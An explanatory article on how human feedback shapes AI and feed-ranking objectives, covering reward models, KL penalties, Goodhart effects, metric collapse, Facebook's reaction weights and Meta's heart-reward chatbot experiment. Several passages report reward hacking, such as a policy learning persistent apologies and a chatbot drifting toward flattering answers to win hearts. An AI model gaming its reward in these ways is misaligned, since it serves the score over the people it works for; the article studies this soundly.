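# Revising an AI system's objective with human feedback: stability, metric collapse and drift

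## What it means to revise a learning system's objective with human feedback

Revising a learning system's objective with human feedback means using people's judgements to change the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. Some systems never need this. A chess program, for example, can keep training on its win rate because the definition of winning is fixed. A chatbot, a coding assistant or the software that orders a news feed has no such ready-made measure, so its developers build one from ratings, reactions and rules, observe how the system behaves, and then revise the measure. These revisions sometimes stabilize the system, and sometimes make it oscillate or leave it raising a score that no longer means much.

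### The policy and its objective

Researchers call the system being trained the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a piece of text. The policy gives every possible text a probability, then draws one according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the *parameters*, the numbers inside the neural network, of which there are often billions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

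The score, or reward, usually has several components. Each is a *reward term*, such as a score for helpfulness or for safety, and the *objective* adds them up:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is an output's score on term i, and wᵢ is that term's weight. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes this sum, with every wᵢ fixed throughout training, as the prevailing practice for language models with more than one goal. The weights determine which outputs training favours. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, the totals are 0.68 and 0.69, so training favours the safer answer. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the totals are 0.72 and 0.66, so training favours the more helpful one.

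Both the wᵢ and a network's parameters are commonly called weights. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), for instance, uses "future weights" to refer to a network's parameters. A company that "changes the weights" may therefore have edited one line of a configuration file or retrained an entire network. From here on, *objective weight* means wᵢ, and *parameter* means a number inside a network.

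### Turning comparisons into a score

A program can directly compute some reward terms, such as whether code passes its tests, but not others, such as helpfulness and tone. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can express human preferences as an exact formula, so data about preferences has to serve as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Most of this data comes from annotators comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer.

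A *reward model* is a second neural network that learns from these choices to predict how people would rate an output. The link between choices and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the backbone of reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

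P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The size of those differences depends on how consistently the annotators chose. A reward model retrained on new comparisons can therefore produce scores with a different spread, and an objective weight that suited the old scores may not suit the new ones.

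*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a policy to score well on a reward model. Lambert notes that this single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the annotator's culture and the rating interface's influence on people's choices. RLHF then optimizes the policy heavily against this "moving, noisy proxy".

To keep the policy from running too far after that proxy, designers usually subtract a cost, the *KL penalty* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). It measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training:

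average reward − β × average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

In this expression, π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to output y, and both averages are taken over the policy's outputs. The penalty is zero if the two models agree everywhere, and β sets its strength. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the policy that maximises this expression multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, and one has a reward one point higher. That output becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. The penalty doesn't depend on quality, so it limits real improvements as much as tricks that only raise the reward.

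### Where people come in

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators, users and engineers each shaped the objective of a chatbot at Meta. Annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and labelled others for safety. Users could press on an answer to leave a heart, and an additional reward model learned to predict the hearts. Engineers then weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the run.

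These kinds of feedback give a designer different information. Annotators follow written guidelines and judge the outputs they are given. Users react when they choose to. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, often at the close of a friendly conversation, so a missing heart is very weak evidence about the quality of an answer. An engineer who edits a term in the objective changes the score of every output at once without labeling any of them. Such an edit can also create a new shortcut to a high score. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, relay a case in which researchers rewarded a system for including in its answers the entities it had looked up. The system could then earn the reward by looking up one entity, copying it into its answer and stopping.

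The process is a loop. The policy produces outputs, and people compare them, react to them or complain about them. Their feedback changes the objective, either through a reward model retrained on new labels or because someone adds a term or changes a weight. Training against the changed objective changes the policy, and people then judge its new outputs. Each update therefore affects which outputs the next round of feedback can cover. If annotators slightly over-reward long answers in one round, the next round may offer them only pairs of long answers, and their comparisons then can't show that a short answer would have been better.

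Designers revise the objective, even though keeping it fixed would end the feedback loop, partly because early judgements cover only early behaviour. Annotators compared outputs from an earlier version of the policy, and training moves the policy toward outputs that nobody has compared. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to score apologies highly. The policy came to apologise persistently, its rewards rose, and the training run collapsed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) identifies generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling. The resulting failure, in which the reward rises while real quality falls, is called reward model overoptimisation.

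The usual response is *iterated RLHF*, in which each round of training uses fresh judgements and a retrained reward model. The fresh judgements are often *on-policy data*, meaning feedback on outputs from the version of the policy about to be updated. Zhang and colleagues call this the standard remedy and add that it is costly and slow.

What people want also changes. Lambert lists the conditions under which economists can represent someone's preferences with a single number and finds that RLHF meets essentially none of them. Preferences depend on context and on how the question is framed, and they shift during and after labelling, so even a perfect record of last year's judgements would go out of date.

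### Instability and drift

*Instability* means that successive updates swing back and forth or diverge instead of settling. For example, a team sees a harmful answer and doubles the objective's weight on safety. The chatbot starts refusing ordinary requests, so the team halves the weight, and the harmful answers return. The weight swings because each correction, though reasonable on its own, is too large.

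*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a runaway in the training of a coding model. Within 30 steps, the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. The run continued without crashing, but outputs that should have been multi-line code edits shrank to about four tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The task was so hard that almost no attempt earned any reward, and the policy converged on a short output that did no damage.

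*Drift* is gradual change over successive updates. Three different things can drift. The policy drifts as its outputs move away from those of earlier versions, which the KL penalty measures. A reward model's accuracy can drift even if its parameters stay fixed, because the outputs it scores keep changing. People's preferences also drift, independently of training. Each kind of drift needs a different remedy. For example, a stronger KL penalty slows policy drift but does not correct a reward model whose annotators have changed their minds.

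### Metric collapse

"Metric collapse" has no settled technical meaning, and neither do related terms. "Reward collapse" appeared in 2023 in the title of Song, Cai and colleagues' *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*. In work by He and colleagues, "reward collapse" means that distinct combinations of rewards produce the same training signal. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), it refers to a training run in which answers shrink below a set length and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) studies cases where optimising one metric implies optimality in another. Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" for cases where a policy exploits a reward model's blind spots and retraining then reinforces them.

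From here on, metric collapse means that a measure has stopped guiding training. This can happen because the measure no longer tracks the goal, no longer separates good outputs from bad, or because another term in the objective far outweighs it.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

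Noise alone can cause the regressional variant. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest scores also selects errors that happen to raise the score. When goal and error vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, an output that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

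Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between a measure and its goal fails, either because the learned relationship was too simple or because the true relationship is different there. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in storms beyond its design limit. A reward model trained only on brief apologies has a similar problem when it must score a full page of them.

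In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and this breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure of learning, but the students haven't learned more.

The adversarial variant involves other agents with aims of their own. The standard example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them. Users who tailor their posts to a ranking formula are another example. A policy under training is harder to classify. It need not have aims in the way a cobra breeder does, but training favors whatever raises the reward, and the result can look just as opportunistic. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises the measured reward in a way the designers did not want.

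A small invented example shows how a proxy can look sound and still fail. Ten answers to one question have these scores from a reward model, and these marks for real quality from a careful judge:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Real quality | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

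Across all ten answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.85, which most people would accept as a good proxy. Among the top four it is −1, so a higher score means a worse answer. This could happen if H, I and J padded a good answer with more and more apologies. Picking at random from all ten answers gives an average quality of 5. Picking from the top four raises the average to 7.5, but narrowing the choice further lowers it, to 6.5 for the top two and 6 for the top scorer alone.

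Training with a KL penalty produces the same curve. If the reference model assigns equal probability to all ten answers, average quality is 6.0 at β = 5, 6.6 at β = 2, and 6.2 at β = 0.5. The average reward-model score rises from 7.0 to 8.5 to 9.8 across these settings, so anyone watching only the score would miss the drop in quality.

Real scorers show a similar pattern. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues tested grading checklists written by a language model. The initial checklists agreed with the judge on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The evaluation counted ties as errors, so part of the gap may come from checklists that could not tell two strong answers apart rather than from checklists that ranked them backwards. Their theoretical analysis also found that reversing the order of the best outputs ruins the result as the policy moves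 further from the reference model, while ranking just the top 10% correctly is nearly enough.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had a higher average score, but the scores of incorrect ones were often more spread out, so incorrect responses could take many of the highest scores. In some settings, accuracy did not rise steadily as the reward model chose from more candidates. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which reward models that separate good answers from bad quite well also assign different scores to equally good answers. A policy can learn to pursue these differences even though they don't reflect quality.

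A measure can also stop helping because it saturates, meaning that every output gets the same score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's spread. If all the outputs earn 1, or all earn 0, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while this happens. A measure may saturate because the policy has met the goal or because the test was too easy, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

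Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure the saturation of a reward term as its average reward, rescaled so that 0 is its lowest possible value and 1 its highest. A term close to 1 can still have considerable influence when its weight in the objective is fixed, because its small remaining variations still enter the sum.

He and colleagues give an example with four outputs. One reward term is near its ceiling and varies only by chance, by up to 0.03 either way. Another has just begun to distinguish the outputs. The first output earns 0.04 on it and the rest earn nothing, which puts the first output 0.03 above the group's average. By chance, that output is also 0.03 below average on the saturated term. The two differences cancel, so training does not reinforce the one output that showed progress, and it most strongly reinforces an output that scored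 well by chance.

One term in an objective can dominate another even if its weight is smaller. A term's effect on the total depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary. A weight of 0.7 on a score that ranges from 0.90 to 0.92 moves the total by at most 0.014, while a weight of 0.1 on a score that ranges from 0 to 1 can move it by 0.1, about seven times as much. The weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what a system is training toward.

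In an experiment in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, training rewarded brevity in correct answers with a strength of 0.3 and, in some runs, also penalised length in wrong answers. Every run with that penalty eventually collapsed, even one where its nominal strength was only 0.01, and the collapse did not occur without it. GRPO's arithmetic may explain this. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's spread scales even a tiny difference up to full size.

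Metric collapse is also distinct from *model collapse*, the degradation that occurs when models train, over successive generations, on data that earlier models produced. Model collapse can occur without any reward. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes how rare cases in the data fade first, while overall accuracy stays steady because it depends mostly on common cases. Fresh human-written text addresses the cause of model collapse, but it would not correct a reward model that overrates apologies. Such a reward model can mislead a policy in the first round of training, even when people produced all the data.

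## Facebook's news feed: people changing the weights by hand

Between 2017 and 2020, Facebook employees changed the weight of an emoji reaction in its news feed formula by hand. The weights are public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, passed internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021.

The news feed is the scroll of posts that people see when they open Facebook. For each post, software predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or share it, multiplies each prediction by an objective weight and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top. This is the familiar weighted sum of reward terms, but an edited weight can reorder feeds almost at once because Facebook recomputes the scores whenever someone refreshes the feed. A language model needs further training before a new weight takes effect. Publishers and politicians adapt more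 slowly than the feed, as they notice which posts spread and write more of them.

### A score built in little over a month

In 2017, Facebook users liked, commented and reshared less, and wrote fewer personal posts. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company's data scientists never really figured out why. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interactions with friends and family. He cited research linking passive viewing to lower well-being, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. Staff also hoped the change would reverse the decline in activity. They called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

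Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* uses an internal note from December 2017 to describe how staff chose the weights in little over a month. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback was meaningful to them. They also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post. For the first half of 2018, they chose 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, 15 for an RSVP to an event (30 in Hagey and Horwitz's account) and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment needed about five distinct words to count as significant. Staff could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

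The survey respondents had cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and the multipliers only partly reflected this. If a close friend's reaction kept its full value, a stranger's long comment, at 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, counted for more than a close friend's heart, at 5. The experiments had a different weakness, because a comment can prompt its recipient to post again without being worth reading. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited. The note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

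### The weight on a reaction, 2017 to 2020

Facebook added love, haha, wow, sad and angry reactions alongside the like button in 2016. From 2017, each of these reactions counted as five likes. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report from the documents that staff took an emoji as a sign of a stronger response because choosing one takes an extra step. Facebook also tended to put high weights on new features that it wanted people to adopt. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes a message in which one employee asked whether the fivefold weight would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, to which a colleague answered that it was possible.

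The values below, in likes per reaction, come from Merrill and Oremus's report in the *Washington Post*.

| Date | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Proposals of 2019, dropped | 4 | 1 or 0 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Metz gives the same figures for the launch of MSI and for anger in 2020, though the internal announcement that Metz cites scheduled the final change for around 1 October. Sources disagree about the 2018 figure. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* says that only anger fell to 4 and the other reactions stayed at 5. But Merrill and Oremus report one weight for all the emotions after that cut, and Metz reports that all reactions still counted equally in December 2019, so it is more likely that anger and the other reactions all fell to 4. Published accounts also disagree about the weight of haha and wow after September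 2020, which Techdirt gives as 1.5.

Two hypothetical posts show how these changes affected ranking. A photo of a garden gets 100 likes and 10 loves, while an attack on a politician gets 40 likes and 30 angry reactions. Both get the same number of comments and shares, so these don't affect which post ranks higher.

| Weights | Garden photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 150 | 190 |
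| 2018 | 140 | 160 |
| 2019 proposals, with anger at 1 | 140 | 70 |
| 2020 | 115 | 85 |
| September 2020 | 120 | 40 |

When every reaction has the same weight, the attack leads if that weight is above 3. Cutting the weight from 5 to 4 therefore narrowed the gap without changing the order, and cutting it to 1.5 reversed the order.

However, as long as love and anger have the same weight, the attack scores the same as a birth announcement with 40 likes and 30 loves. The 2019 proposals gave the two reactions different weights, and they depended on executives being "comfortable with the principle of different values for different reaction types". The company dropped the plan at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that the company had chosen caution, meaning that it would not rank one emotion above another. But equal weights were also a judgement about emotions, because they made anger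 count as much as love towards promoting a post.

The cut to 1.5 followed research showing that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. For the final step, staff considered setting the weight for anger to 0 or 0.5. According to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, they asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable".

Techdirt objects that the *Post*'s headline and graphic lead readers to think Facebook singled out anger, when the fivefold weight applied to all five new reactions. The Cato Institute adds that people used love 25 to 30 times as often as anger. One of the documents, from 2020, supports this, listing 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions a week. With likes worth one point and the other two worth five, anger would supply about 2% of the points from those three buttons. The objection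 is right about the company's intentions and about anger's share of the total. But a feed ranks individual posts against each other, so a reaction that is rare overall can still decide the order among the posts where it is concentrated.

### Angry posts and the people who wrote them

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Wow and haha reactions were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. The meaning of the angry face was ambiguous. Merrill and Oremus note that Zuckerberg had once publicly suggested using it to express dislike, although the formula used it to show similar posts more often.

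Publishers had noticed the new incentives by the autumn of 2018. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that divisive material was spreading while BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled. He cited a post mocking white people that had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter because it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year. But an internal Facebook analysis from November 2018 gave the complaint some support. BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and a review of 13 other popular publishers and sites showed that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

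Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents were the surest way to get engagement. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their tone, but parties in several countries gave similar accounts. Hagey and Horwitz report that some said they had shifted their policies as well as their language.

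Most of these complaints concern comments and reshares, which carried far more weight than emoji. If the invented attack also provoked ten more long comments than the garden photo, it would gain 300 points under the 2018 values, and setting anger to zero would not come close to closing the gap. Another term, "downstream MSI", raised posts that the software predicted would draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced its role for political and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that this limited false content. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the company was judging a repair to the score by its effect on that same score.

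One way Facebook tried to push harmful posts down was to halve their scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no ceiling and that a few reached a billion. A post with a billion points stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved. This is a form of metric collapse in which one term swamps another, and it made the safeguard useless on the posts that spread furthest.

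MSI worked at first as a way to revive activity. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But the company had found in April 2018 that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI no longer helped to increase visits.

When Facebook set the weight of the anger reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. One document reported no effect on users' level of activity, so the feared trade-off did not appear. The change to anger may not explain all of the improvement, because the same overhaul included other changes, such as raising the weights of the love and sad reactions to 2 and no longer counting single-character comments, which had each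 been worth 15 likes.

Defending Facebook, Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had an integrity team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had run three tests of MSI before launch and that earlier rankings had also counted likes, comments and shares. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cites a former integrity worker who thinks outsiders easily misread the leaked documents because they don't know the company's internal posting culture. These are reasons not to treat the formula as the cause of political division, but they do less to explain why a change that apparently didn't reduce activity took more than a year to get from proposal to launch.

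### Choosing weights on principle

Platforms usually choose weights through experiments on users, surveys and judgement. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) propose three criteria instead. *Value-faithfulness* is how much more often people perform an action, such as a like, on posts they value on reflection than on posts they don't. *Strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for a producer to inflate the action without improving the post. *Noisiness* is the variance in the software's predictions of the action, which tends to be high for rare actions because there is less data to learn from.

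Their model has one user and two producers, one of whom offers the more valuable item. The weights that most often put the better item first satisfy

wⱼ ∝ VFⱼ / σⱼ²

where VFⱼ is the value-faithfulness of action j and σⱼ² is the variance of its predictions. Suppose pressing a "more like this" button is twice as faithful as a like, but its predictions have four times the variance. The button should then get half the weight of a like. Facebook's argument for weighting reactions heavily, that they take more effort than a like, concerned only faithfulness. Reactions were also much rarer than likes, which may have made them harder to predict.

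More surprisingly, the formula does not include strategy-robustness. Each producer gains from a higher rank exactly what the other loses, and both face the same costs, so in equilibrium they put the same effort into gaming the score. Their efforts cancel, and the better item comes first as often as if neither had tried. The effort is still wasted, so the producers would be better off with more weight on actions that are hard to game. But this result holds only if gaming doesn't change the item's value. The Polish party described changing what it posted, and in such a case strategy-robustness matters to users too.

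Milli and colleagues tested the formula on links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, taken from a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They compared three sets of weights on likes and the five reactions: their optimal weights, weights based on faithfulness alone, and Facebook's own five-to-one ratio. They estimated the first two from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. The optimal weights gave users the most value and produced less misinformation and more reliable websites among the top links.

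The first of these results is weaker because the experiment had no direct measure of value. It counted a love reaction as one unit of value and scored every other reaction by its correlation with love. Facebook's ratio does not favour love over anger, so it was bound to score poorly on that scale. The results on misinformation and websites are more persuasive because they rest on fact-checkers' ratings and expert assessments. Even so, the optimal weights emphasised love and wow most, and Facebook's researchers had found that wow was more common on toxic posts. The experiment also could not show how publishers would have adapted to the new weights.

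### What people click on and what they say they want

A platform can also ask people directly what they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

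The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers spread), and by 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24 SD, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. The recent tweets came from accounts people chose to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the differences.

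Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking increases the time people spend on the site, so for politics, the ranking that increases time spent differs from the one people say they prefer.

The researchers then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by their answers, scoring a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because the re-sorting removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, it became much less common, and the feed did not tilt further toward the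 reader's own side. The test used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them selected for engagement, so it can't show what a platform with millions of posts could do. The study also covers a single point in time, before any publisher could adapt to a feed based on stated preferences.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of engagement depart furthest from people's values. The researchers studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024, comparing the values people professed, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts but −0.15 for the values that X's ranking amplified.

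Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. This resembles Facebook's 30 points for a comment. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and the ranking then shows them more of those posts. They had engagement records with value labels from only 149 participants, and they say the hypothesis still needs a causal test.

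### Changes at Meta and X in 2026

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has begun to predict survey answers as well as clicks. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in the short-video feed that asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. By this standard, the rules Meta had used to identify interests were right only 48.3% of the time. Meta now trains a model on the answers, after correcting for some groups' lower response rates. In Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026), two models estimate how close a user feels to each friend, one from surveys and one from interactions on the site. In 2018, staff chose multipliers such as 0.5 and 0.3 for the same purpose.

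The choice of survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance*, a paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, proposes asking people whether they intend to return to the platform. Their answers are stated preferences, but they are closer to the company's interest in retention than to whether someone was glad to have seen a post. Survey answers are scarce and hard to predict, and Milli and colleagues observed in 2025 that engagement still dominated ranking decisions.

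X has moved further from hand-built components. The 2023 code had hundreds of hand-engineered features, and helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, recalls a weight of about −369 for a reported post and +75 for a reply that the author engaged with. The code that X released in January and May 2026 relies mainly on a single transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Removing hand-engineered features changes the inputs to the predictions, but it does not by itself remove the need to decide how much a predicted reply should count relative to a predicted like. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann calls the new code less transparent than it may seem. Earlier versions revealed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, the platform's owner. Such a preference would be much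 harder to find in a trained model's parameters.

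## Adding users' reactions to a chatbot's reward: Meta's experiment and the GPT-4o rollback

Facebook used reactions to decide which existing posts to show. A chatbot developer can train on reactions, so that they influence what the system writes. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' votes to ChatGPT's training objective, along with several other changes, and withdrew the updated model within days. In July, Meta published an experiment comparing three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions. OpenAI's failure is better known, but the mechanism is much easier to see in Meta's experiment because Meta published its reward weights and results.

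### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues chose hearts as the signal for Meta's chatbot because they wanted one that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They checked the link by looking at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for factors such as the number of first-day prompts, they found that a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up votes and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down votes. These are only correlations, since people who already like the chatbot may leave more hearts and also come back more often, whatever the quality of the answers.

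Hearts are so rare that a random sample of a million messages would contain about 1,000. The team therefore over-sampled messages with hearts until they made up 100,000 of its one million training examples. Each example held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter network on these examples to estimate the probability of a heart, which it called P[Love].

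Unlike annotators' comparisons, these examples came from separate conversations, so a heart might reflect the user's mood or an earlier answer. In a side experiment on public data, a reward model trained on separate examples was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on pairs, which suggests that using separate examples does little harm.

When the team tested P[Love] on pairs of messages from later conversations, one with a heart and one without, it ranked the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The answers it scored highest were warm and encouraging, and many were farewells. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when the chatbot turns them down. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the team kept them and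 relied on the separate safety term to compensate.

The team then tested whether P[Love] could forecast users' reactions to a new version of the chatbot. They took ten versions, none directly optimised for hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. They compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in its heart rate in A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions and compare their behaviour. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, but even that would be useful. Han and colleagues proposed blocking any release for which P[Love] predicts a lower heart rate, provided that developers check helpfulness, factuality and safety separately.

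### Three runs with different weights on hearts

The team next used P[Love] as a reward term. They trained three policies from the same starting model with the same method. For each prompt, they sampled four answers and trained the policy toward the selected one, with a KL penalty. All three runs weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline run, 0.1 in the moderate run and 0.3 in the aggressive run.

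Nobody lowered the weights on helpfulness and safety, but both terms lost influence relative to the total. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives these shares:

| Run | Helpfulness | Safety | Hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 63.6% | 27.3% | 9.1% |
| Aggressive | 53.8% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

Dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. Adding hearts with a weight of 0.3 therefore ranks answers the same way as cutting helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.54 and safety from 0.3 to 0.23, then giving hearts the remaining 0.23.

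Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for hearts, and a flattering one scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. Without hearts, the honest answer wins by 0.83 to 0.73. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, it still wins, by 0.85 to 0.81. With a weight of 0.3, it loses by 0.89 to 0.97. The order reverses once the weight passes one sixth, so a team could raise it several times without changing the ranking before another increase reverses it.

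Meta's arrangement differed slightly from this sum. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks rather than three scores for one answer. Han and colleagues still describe the tasks as competing for a fixed optimisation budget, so that effort on hearts leaves less for helpfulness and safety.

| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
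| Hearts per million prompts (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

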